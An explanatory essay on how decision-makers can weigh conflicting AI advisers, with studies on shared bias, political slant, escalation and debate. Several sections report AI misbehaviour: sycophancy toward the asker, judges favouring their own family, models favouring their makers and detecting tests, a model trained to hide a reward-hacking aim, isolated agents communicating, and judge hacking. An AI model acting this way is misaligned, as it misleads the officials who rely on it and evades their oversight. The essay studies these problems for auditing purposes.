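Suppose the shared bias is 4 percentage points, the advisers' own biases have a standard deviation of 6, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. The mean squared error, the average squared gap between the answer and the truth, is then the sum of three parts.

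| What the ministry averages | Shared bias | Own bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer from one adviser | 16 | 36 | 9 | 61 |
| Nine answers from one adviser | 16 | 36 | 1 | 53 |
| One answer from each of five advisers | 16 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 25 |
| One answer from each of nine advisers | 16 | 4 | 1 | 21 |

However many advisers the ministry adds, the error never falls below 16, the square of the shared bias.

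Comparing the answers doesn't expose the shared bias either. If 50% of patients will take part and the shared bias is +4 points, an adviser whose own bias is −6 answers 48% on average, and one whose own bias is +6 answers 60%. If the shared bias were +24, they would answer 68% and 80%. The gap is 12 points in both cases, so officials can tell that the two advisers differ, but not which is closer to the truth or how far the whole panel is from it.

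Whether a comparison reveals bias also depends on which models are on the panel. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues. DeepSeek's output consistently supported the Chinese government, while the other models mostly took the opposite stance. A panel without a Chinese model might not have shown that disagreement. On eight of the issues, all nine models leaned the same way, so comparing them could not show whether they were biased.

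### Different readings of the same documents

Bias can affect what an adviser notices as well as what it recommends. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), six commercial models received identical prompts and scoring guides. The guides had 31 items grouped under national security, safety, civil rights, competition and industrial policy. The study used 91 laws and other documents that the researchers chose as good examples of each subject.

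The models usually agreed on a document's main subject but differed on how much else it contained. For the EU's Digital Markets Act, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 both gave competition 100 out of 100, and gave industrial policy 2.5 and 0 respectively. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to spread their scores more widely. In their May 2026 article on the study, Carvão and colleagues report that Grok put more than 80% of its weight on a single subject over a third of the time. When the researchers asked about a US rule on exporting AI technology, ChatGPT and Claude identified its cybersecurity and audit requirements, but Grok treated it as mainly an export control. An official who relied on Grok alone might not have learned of those requirements.

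The article reports that the pattern also held in 883 further documents, and treats this consistency as evidence of a real difference between models. The consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it can't rule out an effect of the prompt, because the researchers used the same prompt design throughout and left tests of other wordings for later. They also warn that updating a model could narrow or widen the differences, and advise agencies to record the model, version and prompt used for each analysis.

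The larger set also provides less evidence than the article suggests. The paper's chart of the 883 documents covers only GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and the researchers' own scoring program. The article groups Kimi with the models that gave many zeros, while the paper groups it with those that spread their scores.

The comparison also doesn't show which model read the documents correctly. The researchers' program measures how similar a passage's meaning is to each item on the rubric, and most of its scores fall between 40 and 65. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may be this close together partly because of how the program represents text. The program also doesn't distinguish between a law that promotes something and one that restricts it. Grok may have missed important provisions, or the program may have given weight to passing mentions, and somebody has to read the law to find out.

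The way an organisation uses a model can matter as much as which model it buys. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes how Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle, of the University of Cambridge, looked for themes in 63 United Nations documents on AI in four ways:

- Five experts read and labelled the documents by hand.
- A statistical program grouped words that often appear together, and produced 14 rough topics with no supporting quotations.
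- An analyst worked with a customised version of GPT-4 under a written protocol. It attached 713 labels to quotations, from which the researchers built 12 themes.
- A script sent each document to a GPT model automatically. It returned 473 labels and 57 overlapping themes, which the researchers merged into nine.

All four methods found the same core subjects, such as human rights and security, but the experts noticed unstated assumptions that the models missed. Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing among the methods, because each balances speed, cost, depth and human control differently. Even in the automated version, whoever wrote the rules for merging 57 themes into nine determined what the final themes would be. Two officials could therefore give the same documents to similar models, get different themes, and wrongly conclude that one of the models was biased.

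### Political slant and flattery

Researchers have measured several biases in current models. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, May 2026) tested six models on three standard sets of political questions, and all six leaned left on all three. On 500 highly partisan questions from US opinion surveys, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70% to 77% of the time.

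Comparing the six models with one another would not have exposed a slant they all shared. Törnberg and Schimmel could see it because they had survey answers from real Democrats and Republicans. Other models may differ more from one another. In *PoliticsBench* (March 2026), a role-play test, seven of eight models leaned left. Grok's average was slightly to the right, but the lean was not statistically significant.

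Törnberg and Schimmel then added a sentence in which the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share of answers closer to Democrats fell to between 14% and 43%. When the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85% and 93%. This is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to give users the answers they seem to want. Without such a sentence, the models usually identified the asker as a researcher or pollster. When asked which answer that person wanted, the models chose the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time.

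Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that part of the measured slant comes from models adjusting to whoever they presume is asking. The experiment supports this, but they also stress a weak piece of evidence, the correlation of 0.80 between how far left a model started and how far right it moved. They calculated each move from the model's starting point, so if all six models end up in roughly the same place when they address a Republican, those that started further left will have moved further, whatever the reason.

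For the ministry, sycophancy is worse than an adviser's own bias because the same official usually writes the question for all five advisers. If she mentions that the minister is keen on the measure, all five estimates may rise together, and their agreement will partly reflect what she wrote. Sycophancy also extends beyond party politics. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research from the same year in which AI systems approved of users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical.

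### Judges that favour their own family

A ministry may let one AI adviser choose the best of several answers. Microsoft's Council already uses a model to compare reports by two others. The choice will be biased if the judging model favours answers from its own model family, meaning related models from one developer.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, September 2026) tested four families of freely available models. Judges from each family compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. No judge evaluated its own answers.

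Awuni and colleagues measured favouritism by comparing each judge's support for its own family's answers with the other judges' support for the same answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three. Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, so both judges were biased by 7.6 percentage points. Across the four families, the bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. A simpler measure, whether a judge prefers its own family's answers to other families' answers, mixes bias with differences in quality. By that measure, the Qwen judge looked very biased, with a gap of 16 points, and the Yi judge looked fair. Much of the Qwen judge's gap reflected quality, since the other judges also tended to prefer Qwen's answers.

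Comparison works well here because the bias differs from judge to judge. It would not reveal a preference that all the judges shared, such as one for longer answers. Each judge could predict text from its own model family more easily, which may explain much of the favouritism. Allowing for this reduced the measured effect by 61%. The order of the answers was a bigger problem, as swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases.

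The models in this test were fairly old, and results elsewhere conflict. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a November study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the ministry can't solve the problem by deleting names. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), a June study that compared judges with human raters, found no significant favouritism in any of the three model families it tested. The ministry should probably use a judge from outside the panel's families where it can, and have it compare the answers in both orders.

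### Leanings towards escalation

In foreign policy, one worry is that AI advisers will recommend force too readily. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), published in August, is the largest test of this. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises that could escalate. Eight models advised one of the states involved by choosing from a fixed list of options. The researchers varied which state the models advised and some of the wording, and ran every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 responses.

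In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of their responses. The lowest and highest rates both came from Chinese models. Nearly all of these choices were threats, and every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its responses.

Noise accounts for some of the difference. Only 43% of the crisis prompts got the same answer in all five runs. DeepSeek was among the most escalatory models, but 78% of its nuclear choices came on prompts where it chose a non-nuclear option in at least one other run. An official who asked each model once could easily mistake chance for a hawkish leaning. Leanings also varied with the subject. Claude never chose to use nuclear weapons, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

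Jensen and colleagues had no answers from human experts, partly because experts disagree so much that they would have needed a large and varied group. Their results therefore show that GLM recommends nuclear threats more often than ERNIE, but not whether either does so too often. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that an earlier study, by Lamparth and colleagues in 2024, compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive. Those models are now old, but comparing models with experts could reveal a bias that all the models share, if one accepts the experts as the standard.

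The models' choices also varied with the country they advised. On average, they chose nuclear options in 31% of responses when they advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. This difference need not be bias, because states have different doctrines. In a smaller check, a quarter of the responses that advised China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Which country draws the most aggressive responses may also depend on the test. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier research in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States.

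### When the maker has a stake in the answer

Suppose a ministry is drafting safety rules for AI companies and asks its five AI advisers whether the rules are too strict. Each adviser was made by a company that would have to follow the rules. A human consultant with the same ties would have to declare a conflict of interest.

A panel may expose a slanted answer about a rule that would help one company at another's expense, because the advisers' makers have different interests. Comparison is weakest on rules that would cost all five companies money, since any bias from the makers' interests is then likely to slant the advisers' answers in the same direction.

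There is good evidence that some models favour their makers. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 kinds of prompt. They registered their method before the main experiment, which makes it harder to choose an analysis to suit the results. Another model scored how positive each answer was. The researchers tested whether a company's models were unusually positive about that company, after allowing for how damaging each story was and how positive each model was in general.

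| Company | Estimated favouritism (0 = none, 1 = the maximum) |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

The first four results are statistically significant and the last three are not. On the scoring model's five-point scale, xAI's figure is about 0.6 of a point and OpenAI's is about 0.14. Nobody could detect a shift that small in one conversation. At all four companies with a significant effect, the newest model was the least biased. Developers may be reducing the problem, or newer models may more often recognise when they are being tested.

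Finke and Casper can't tell why the bias exists. A company might train its model to protect the company's reputation, or the bias might arise by accident, for example from training on documents in which employees write warmly about their employer.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in forecasts. The researchers asked models for the probability that the AI boom would collapse within five years, and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular company. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, their maker. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google. Mentioning an investment may have led some models to assess that company's prospects instead of the industry's. But Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also favoured Anthropic when asked whether any company would reach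 human-level AI with language models, in a prompt where the company's name appeared only as a tag on a quoted tweet.

In the investment question, Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that it had affected the estimate. Such a disclosure alerts the reader to possible bias, but she can't tell from it how far to adjust the estimate. Betley and colleagues caution against using these results to rank companies, because they developed most of their tests on Claude and because a model with weaker preferences would show less bias.

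Neither study measured the quality of advice on a real regulation. Finke and Casper came closest when they asked a DeepSeek model whether DeepSeek deserved more regulation because OpenAI had accused it of improperly taking data. The model answered no and pointed out that OpenAI faced lawsuits of its own. They picked that answer because it was unusually favourable, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is. A proper test would have each company's models assess the same draft rule several hundred times, with the rule described sometimes as costly for their maker and sometimes as costly only for a rival.

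### Hidden objectives and inherited traits

A developer, or someone who tampers with a model's training data, could also deliberately give the model an aim and train it to conceal that aim. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find such an aim. They trained a model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in training, even where the graders were wrong. For instance, the model had learned from invented documents that graders gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and it added chocolate where it didn't belong. It had also learned not to reveal that it was seeking high scores.

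Four teams that did not know the aim then investigated the model. Three had access to its internal workings and training data, and they found the aim. The fourth could only question the model, as a customer would, and did not find it. A ministry that compares commercial products is in the same position as the fourth team. The experiment can't show how often real products have such aims, since the researchers planted this one.

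Models can also pass traits to one another through data that seems harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before this training. Other, more harmful traits passed in the same way, even after the researchers removed suspicious numbers from the data.

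The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting points, so a company that trains on a rival's output may be fairly safe from it. The danger is greater when two products are built on the same base model, because they could share a trait that nobody would find by reading the training data. The ministry should ask vendors which base model each product uses.

It should also confirm that its advisers work separately, because in July 2026 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another turned out to have been communicating.

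### Tests for a bias that every adviser shares

Some tests can detect a bias even when all five advisers have it. They either change something that should not affect the answer or compare the answer with something other than another adviser's opinion.

Officials can reverse the framing of a question by asking for the probability that the measure will work and, in a new conversation, the probability that it will fail. The two should add up to 1. If an adviser gives 0.7 and 0.5, it is overrating whichever outcome the question mentions. The test catches this bias even if all five advisers share it. But it would miss an adviser that is too optimistic, since answers of 0.8 for success and 0.2 for failure add up to 1 even if the true probability of success is 0.6.

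Officials can test an AI adviser for bias in a dispute between people by telling it the story once from each side. A model that favours whoever is telling the story will contradict itself. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses 1,591 pairs of such accounts, based on posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The ministry could write a similar pair about a disagreement between a hospital and its patients.

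Officials can also ask the same question with different names, for example about an identical rule for Google and for OpenAI, or an identical proposal from the governing party and from the opposition. Betley and colleagues gave AI agents a file of answers to grade, all written by one model but labelled as the work of several. Every agent they tested gave higher marks to answers labelled as a more capable model's.

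One swap proves little, because answers vary by chance. Suppose an adviser's probability varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and officials want an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level. The number of runs they need for each version is

*n* = 2 × (2.8 × 10 / 5)² ≈ 63

Software can do this in minutes, but officials must judge whether the name carries real information. Different answers for two companies are reasonable if one has a worse safety record.

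The most direct way to measure a shared bias is to test the advisers on questions with known answers. Spiro's finding that three models all overestimated the chance of yes, for example, depended on knowing the outcomes. Once officials know the average error, they can correct for it if the new questions resemble the old ones.

Questions with known answers can also reveal sycophancy. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps only the multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly even when the options are reordered, then adds a user's wrong opinion and counts how often the model abandons the right answer. Models did so more often when the user pressed the opinion over several rounds. A good test for the ministry would be to ask about past measures with known results and add a single sentence, such as "the minister expects this to succeed". Officials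 cannot test for political slant this way, because they must first choose a standard, such as the public's views, and defend that choice. Rules that require governments to buy neutral AI systems face the same difficulty.

Finally, somebody other than the vendor should audit the models. A recent example is *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online content. The Board asked ten models, from companies including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to write flyers and poems that criticised governments. It compared refusals between countries rather than between models, and found that on average the models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14% of requests about those that allow it.

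The models often gave reasons for refusing, but these were unreliable. Some cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. Asking an adviser whether it is biased is therefore no substitute for testing it. The Board could not determine the cause of the refusals because it saw only the models' output.

An auditor with access to training data and a model's internal workings might find the cause, as the three successful teams did. Such an audit should include prompts that look like ordinary work, because a model that detects a test may behave better than it does in daily use. At least 23 of Finke and Casper's samples from Claude models included a remark that the user might be testing the model. The ministry's contract should also require a new audit whenever the vendor replaces the model.

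## Can decision-makers tell which adviser is right?

Even after a thorough audit, the ministry's five advisers may give five different answers, and the minister can't work out the right one herself. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked whether someone in her position can ever have good reason to believe one expert over another. He assumed that this person, the novice, either has no opinion on the subject or doesn't trust the one she has, and has no time to become an expert before deciding.

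Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was there and how good each one's eyesight is. A novice may be able to assess experts in a similar way, without assessing what they say about their subject. Goldman lists five sources of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other's arguments
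- agreement from other experts
- ratings by people who assess experts, including degrees and other credentials
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

### Goldman's evidence when the experts are AI systems

Novices find it hard to use experts' arguments because most of what an expert says is esoteric, meaning that only another expert could check it. Goldman therefore suggests an indirect method. If one expert answers every point the other raises, and the other has no answer in return, the first probably knows more. He adds, with reservations, that quick and smooth replies may also suggest knowledge.

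That last sign is worthless with AI advisers, since a language model can reply quickly and fluently whether it is right or wrong. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) thinks the whole method is weak even with human advisers, because a well-prepared debater will outshine a real expert who lacks debating skill. But some statements in an expert's argument are exoteric, meaning that a novice can check them, such as who a survey covered.

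Goldman himself doubts that agreement is always strong evidence. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond his own opinion. The same is partly true of AI advisers that make the same mistakes. Levy adds that scientists also depend on one another, mostly for good reasons, and that a novice can't tell how much dependence is too much without expertise in the field. Dependence is easier to measure in AI advisers, because officials can give them hundreds of questions with known answers and count how often they get the same ones wrong.

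An AI adviser's closest equivalent to a credential is a benchmark score or an auditor's report, each of which applies to only one version of a model. Evidence about interests is easier to get, because officials know which company made each adviser and can test it for favouritism by swapping company names. Track records probably carry over best from human advisers to AI, if the ministry can collect enough forecasts with known outcomes from the model it is using.

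Levy objects more broadly that such criteria only help a person extend trust from sources she already trusts to new ones, so they help least when she has no idea whom to trust. This gives the ministry a reason to look for facts that officials can check themselves, instead of asking one AI adviser whether another is reliable.

### How people use a panel

The experiments on conflicting AI advice measure overreliance, which means following an adviser when it is wrong. Tsuchiya and Baba studied it in 348 people recruited on a crowdsourcing platform, with the decision trees described earlier as advisers. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind: whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Each time, they made an initial prediction, read the advice of one, three or five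 trees, with a short explanation for each, and then gave a final answer.

People were right 64% of the time before they saw any advice. After advice, accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three advisers and 64% with one. Three advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five were not significantly better than one on any task.

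Anyone who copied a single tree throughout would have scored 70%, which makes the gains less impressive. On dating, the typical participant scored below 70% even with three advisers to compare.

Agreement among the advisers had a much larger effect than the size of the panel. The table covers cases where a participant's first answer differed from the majority answer of a three-adviser panel.

| Task | Kept a correct answer: unanimous panel | Kept a correct answer: split panel | Switched to a correct panel: unanimous | Switched to a correct panel: split |
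|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

People followed the majority less often when the panel was split than when it was unanimous, whether the majority was right or wrong. Whether this helps depends on how often the panel is right when it contradicts the person. In the income task, the stronger deference to a unanimous panel does more good than harm if the panel is right in more than about 47% of such disagreements. In the other two tasks, the threshold is about 60%.

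Tsuchiya and Baba recommend that systems highlight minority views to reduce pressure to conform. Their evidence is suggestive, but they did not assign dissent at random. The cases on which the trees disagreed were probably harder, which may partly explain why people resisted a split panel.

The ministry's panel is split three to two around its threshold of 0.65. In the experiment, 4–1 splits improved people's accuracy on all three tasks, but 3–2 splits brought no significant gain on any. On the income task, people who disagreed with a correct majority switched to its answer 80% of the time when the majority was four, but only 31% of the time when it was three. They also became less confident.

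A little arithmetic shows why a 3–2 vote is such weak evidence. Let each adviser be right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that the three are right and the two wrong is proportional to *p*³(1 − *p*)², and the probability of the reverse is proportional to *p*²(1 − *p*)³. The majority is therefore right with probability

*p*³(1 − *p*)² / [*p*³(1 − *p*)² + *p*²(1 − *p*)³] = *p*

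If five independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, then when they split 3–2, the majority is also right 70% of the time. A minister who reads all five reports learns about as much from the vote as she would from one adviser's answer, and any further benefit has to come from the reasons in the reports.

A decision-maker may not notice how much a unanimous panel is influencing her. Participants rated the pressure they felt from the advisers at no more than 1.6 out of 6 on average, on a scale starting at 0. In a second study, Tsuchiya and Baba gave three-adviser panels human faces, names and a conversational tone, and found no significant change in accuracy or reliance. All these participants were crowdworkers doing short tasks, so an official who spends a week on a question might well behave differently.

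### Debates with human judges

Researchers have also tested whether people judge better when two AI systems argue opposite sides. They usually compare this setup, called debate, with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an assigned answer that is wrong about half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged whether a claim was true before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. Participants could question the AI systems, which could cite reference sources. The study included 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. The claims were narrower than participants' general views. One was that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne bacteria and viruses than surgical masks, and someone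 who believes in masks could easily get it wrong.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues ran a larger experiment in which 507 people each made one judgment. The topics were scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life, which would be built from mirror-image molecules. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments, in three turns of at most 100 words.

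| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, all | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| – mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| – sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues, all | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In Rahman's experiment, debate helped both people with mainstream views and sceptics by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was large for the mainstream group but not statistically significant for sceptics, who also improved with a consultant. People also judged their own certainty better after a debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than the consultancy result. However, the 896 sessions came from only 68 people, so the evidence is weaker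 than the number of sessions suggests.

The 16-point gain in Carro's experiment needs careful interpretation because the debate group began below 50%. If its members had ignored the debate and tossed a coin, their accuracy would have risen by almost nine points. In another condition, people read a debate and then answered a question about a related fact. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

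Combining several people's judgments produced the best results. When Carro and colleagues weighted each judge's vote by stated confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. An unweighted vote rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. They calculated both from judgments they had already collected. Discussion among the human judges after the debate added nothing. Stated confidence was also informative by itself. After a debate, 61% of all judgments were right, compared with 74% of those made with at least 75% confidence. A ministry could have several officials read the same debate, answer separately and state their confidence, and it should be wary of acting if most of them are still unsure.

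It could also let an AI system judge the debate, but the results for AI judges are mixed. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges instructed to imitate particular people reached 78.5% accuracy, well above the human judges. In Carro's experiment, however, debate reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance, and reduced the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72% to 48%. Many of these models started with high scores, probably because the relevant facts were in their training data. A good score on such questions doesn't show that a model can judge a dispute about a new health measure.

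### When a single adviser is usually right

Consultancy is a good test of whether people can resist a persuasive adviser that is wrong. But the adviser in that test is right only about half the time, and a ministry is unlikely to buy one that unreliable. A better comparison for the ministry is between a debate and the best single adviser it could use.

Rahman's results allow a rough estimate. Judges ended up right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If people responded in the same way to a consultant that was right 70% of the time, their accuracy would be

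0.70 × 84% + 0.30 × 37% ≈ 70%

People were right about 70% of the time with debate, and they could have matched that by copying the consultant. Debate therefore looks most useful when no adviser is known to be right more often than that on the kind of question at hand. If one adviser has a much better record, giving its opponent equal time in a debate may make officials less accurate.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this more realistic kind of advice. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, and the researchers feared that people who expect a model to be right will read its arguments too generously. They gave 192 people four questions each, on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants knew the model was right most of the time. Its own answers, recorded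 beforehand, were right on exactly three of the four questions.

People improved after talking to the model, but they were right only 71% of the time, while the model's recorded answers were right 75% of the time. Half the participants had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which gave them no significant overall advantage. It did make them more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. The probabilities these participants gave were also less accurate.

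In the study by Recchia and colleagues, each of the 192 participants had one question for which the model's recorded answer was wrong. They report that 72 participants, or about 37%, still answered it correctly, which is close to the figure from Rahman's experiment. In 20 of these 72 cases, the model had supported the right answer when the participant asked. In 40, the participant had drawn out contradictory statements from the model, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both.

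These results give little reason to expect that human review will reliably improve good advice. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and co-authors, who reviewed 106 experiments and found that people and AI systems working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI and to worsen them when the AI was better. The ministry therefore gains most from its officials' judgement on points they know more about than the advisers do, such as how its own clinics work.

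### Persuasion and flattery

Relying on human judgement is risky because an adviser can be persuasive without being right. In Rahman's experiment, people who began with the correct answer kept it only 49% of the time when a consultant argued for the wrong one. Among those with mainstream views, the figure was 40%. People did respond somewhat to the truth, since 75% of those who began with a wrong answer changed it when a consultant argued for the right one.

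Experiments on more personal choices found weaker or different effects. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared how much people donated after talking to an AI adviser, after talking to another person, or without advice. Participants rated the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but also more sycophantic. The AI advisers gave more facts and justified their recommendations more often, yet donations did not differ between the groups. An official's report that an adviser was convincing is therefore poor evidence of how much it changed her decision.

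Sycophantic advice does not always push people further towards what they already favoured. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. The AI's replies were measurably sycophantic, but talking to it pulled people away from their initial leanings on average. Some people may have moved the other way, and a model that draws consumers away from their initial leanings may still give an official the advice her minister wants.

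A more serious problem arises if AI systems learn which errors their judges make. If officials tend to believe whichever side quotes more statistics, a debater could win by quoting more of them, and adding more officials with the same habit would not help. Voudouris, Witte and Akata call this judge hacking. Their 2026 argument, as summarised by Carro and colleagues, is that systematic errors by judges could allow a dishonest debater to win, and that a varied jury may reduce the risk. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' own experiment were not trained against their judges, so its favourable result does not show that people can judge debaters that have had such training.

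People may also choose an adviser because they like its values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. One adviser recommended the decision that the person's values favoured but gave reasons the person cared less about. Another appealed to the person's main values but recommended the opposite decision. The third recommended the favoured decision and appealed to the person's main values.

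People picked the adviser that shared their reasons but not their decision 40% of the time, more often than either of the others. This suggests that they want more from an adviser than agreement with their choice. The preference weakened when they considered using the advisers for specific tasks. When the task was acting on their behalf, 38% of choices were for no adviser at all. But Park and colleagues inferred each person's favoured decision from a questionnaire on values, so some participants may have agreed with the adviser that was supposed to oppose them.

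These dilemmas had no correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can spot bad reasoning. For the minister, it mainly shows that she may be drawn to an adviser that writes warmly about protecting vulnerable patients, though its tone has no bearing on how many of them will take part. On a factual question, an adviser's reasons matter because they show whether a correct answer was luck. If the adviser that gave 0.9 relied on a survey of people who had already enrolled, the measure may still succeed, but that would be little reason to trust the adviser's next estimate.

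### Do experts judge AI advice better?

Ministers rarely decide alone, and their officials often know a good deal about the subject. Evidence suggests that experts are harder to sway, which helps only when the advice is wrong. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites earlier research in which professional forecasters gave an algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did and lost accuracy as a result. It also cites research in which experienced radiologists who dismissed AI advice were more likely to make a wrong diagnosis.

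Investors show a similar pattern. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), 88 self-described advanced or expert investors moved less towards an AI's advice than 152 people with less experience. The more experienced group still rated the AI higher for moral trust, so asking officials how much they trust a product may not show how much they rely on it.

According to *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), expert quiz players matched their trust to the AI's performance more closely than weaker players did, with a gap of 8% compared with 22%. Trust also improved by 10% between the first round and the seventh. Players ignored good AI answers more often than they followed bad ones (3.9% against 1.7%).

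Quiz players see the right answer almost at once and can learn from it, but officials who choose a health measure may wait years to find out whether it worked. They could get similar practice by working through old policy questions with their AI advisers and seeing the outcome after each one. These results on experts also concern reliance on AI in general, so they do not show how well an expert chooses between AI advisers that contradict each other.

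### When every adviser is wrong

In the debate experiments, one side is always right. Either cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones or they don't, so a judge who finds a fatal error in one side's case can safely choose the other. But real advisers can all be wrong, and then a judge who must choose between them will be wrong too.

Suppose officials pick the right side 70% of the time when one side is right, roughly the rate in Rahman's experiment, and both sides are wrong on a fifth of policy questions. The officials will then reach the right answer only 56% of the time. When both sides are wrong, the debate may not alert them, because the losing side's errors make the winner look good. Experimenters could measure how often this happens by including debates in which both answers are false and letting judges reject both.

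The ministry can avoid part of the problem by asking the debaters a narrower question. It could ask whether the survey included people who had not enrolled, which has a yes-or-no answer, rather than whether the measure will work, which has many possible wrong answers. A debate on the narrower question is much closer to the ones people have judged successfully, and the answer is also easier to check without a debate.

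Argument between the advisers won't expose an error in a premise that none of them disputes. All five may assume, for example, that the ministry can hire enough nurses. Officials can ask each adviser separately to list the assumptions behind its estimate, then look for any that all five share but none supports with a source.

### What a decision-maker can do

The official should write down her own answer, with a probability and a reason, before she reads any advice. She can then see how far the advisers moved her and ask what new fact justified the change. Participants in all four of the main experiments described here answered first, so none shows whether doing so helps. Answering first might even do harm if she becomes attached to her answer. An official who has no view should write 0.5 instead of inventing one.

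Next she should find the premise on which the answers depend. For the health measure, that is the share of patients who will take part. Debate indirectly supports this step, because it directs the judge's attention to the points two advisers dispute. Recchia's finding that opposing arguments helped mainly when the model was wrong also supports it, but neither experiment tested a written comparison of premises. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest arranging conflicting reasons to make them easier to compare, but they have not tested this.

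She should then question each adviser separately. Useful questions include:

- Which one of your premises would change your estimate most if it were false?
- What is the source for that premise, and whom did it study?
- What finding would move your estimate to the other side of 0.65?
- What is the best evidence against your answer?

Decision-makers can ask about the disputed fact again in a new conversation, as a true-or-false question that doesn't mention the measure. If the adviser gives a different answer, its first one deserves less trust. Recchia and colleagues gave similar advice to all their participants, including to ask for specific facts first and to present each possible answer separately, so their experiment can't show whether the advice works. The 40 cases in which probing helped people overcome a wrong answer are encouraging, but people who probe may also have succeeded for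 other reasons. None of these experiments tested asking an adviser what would change its answer.

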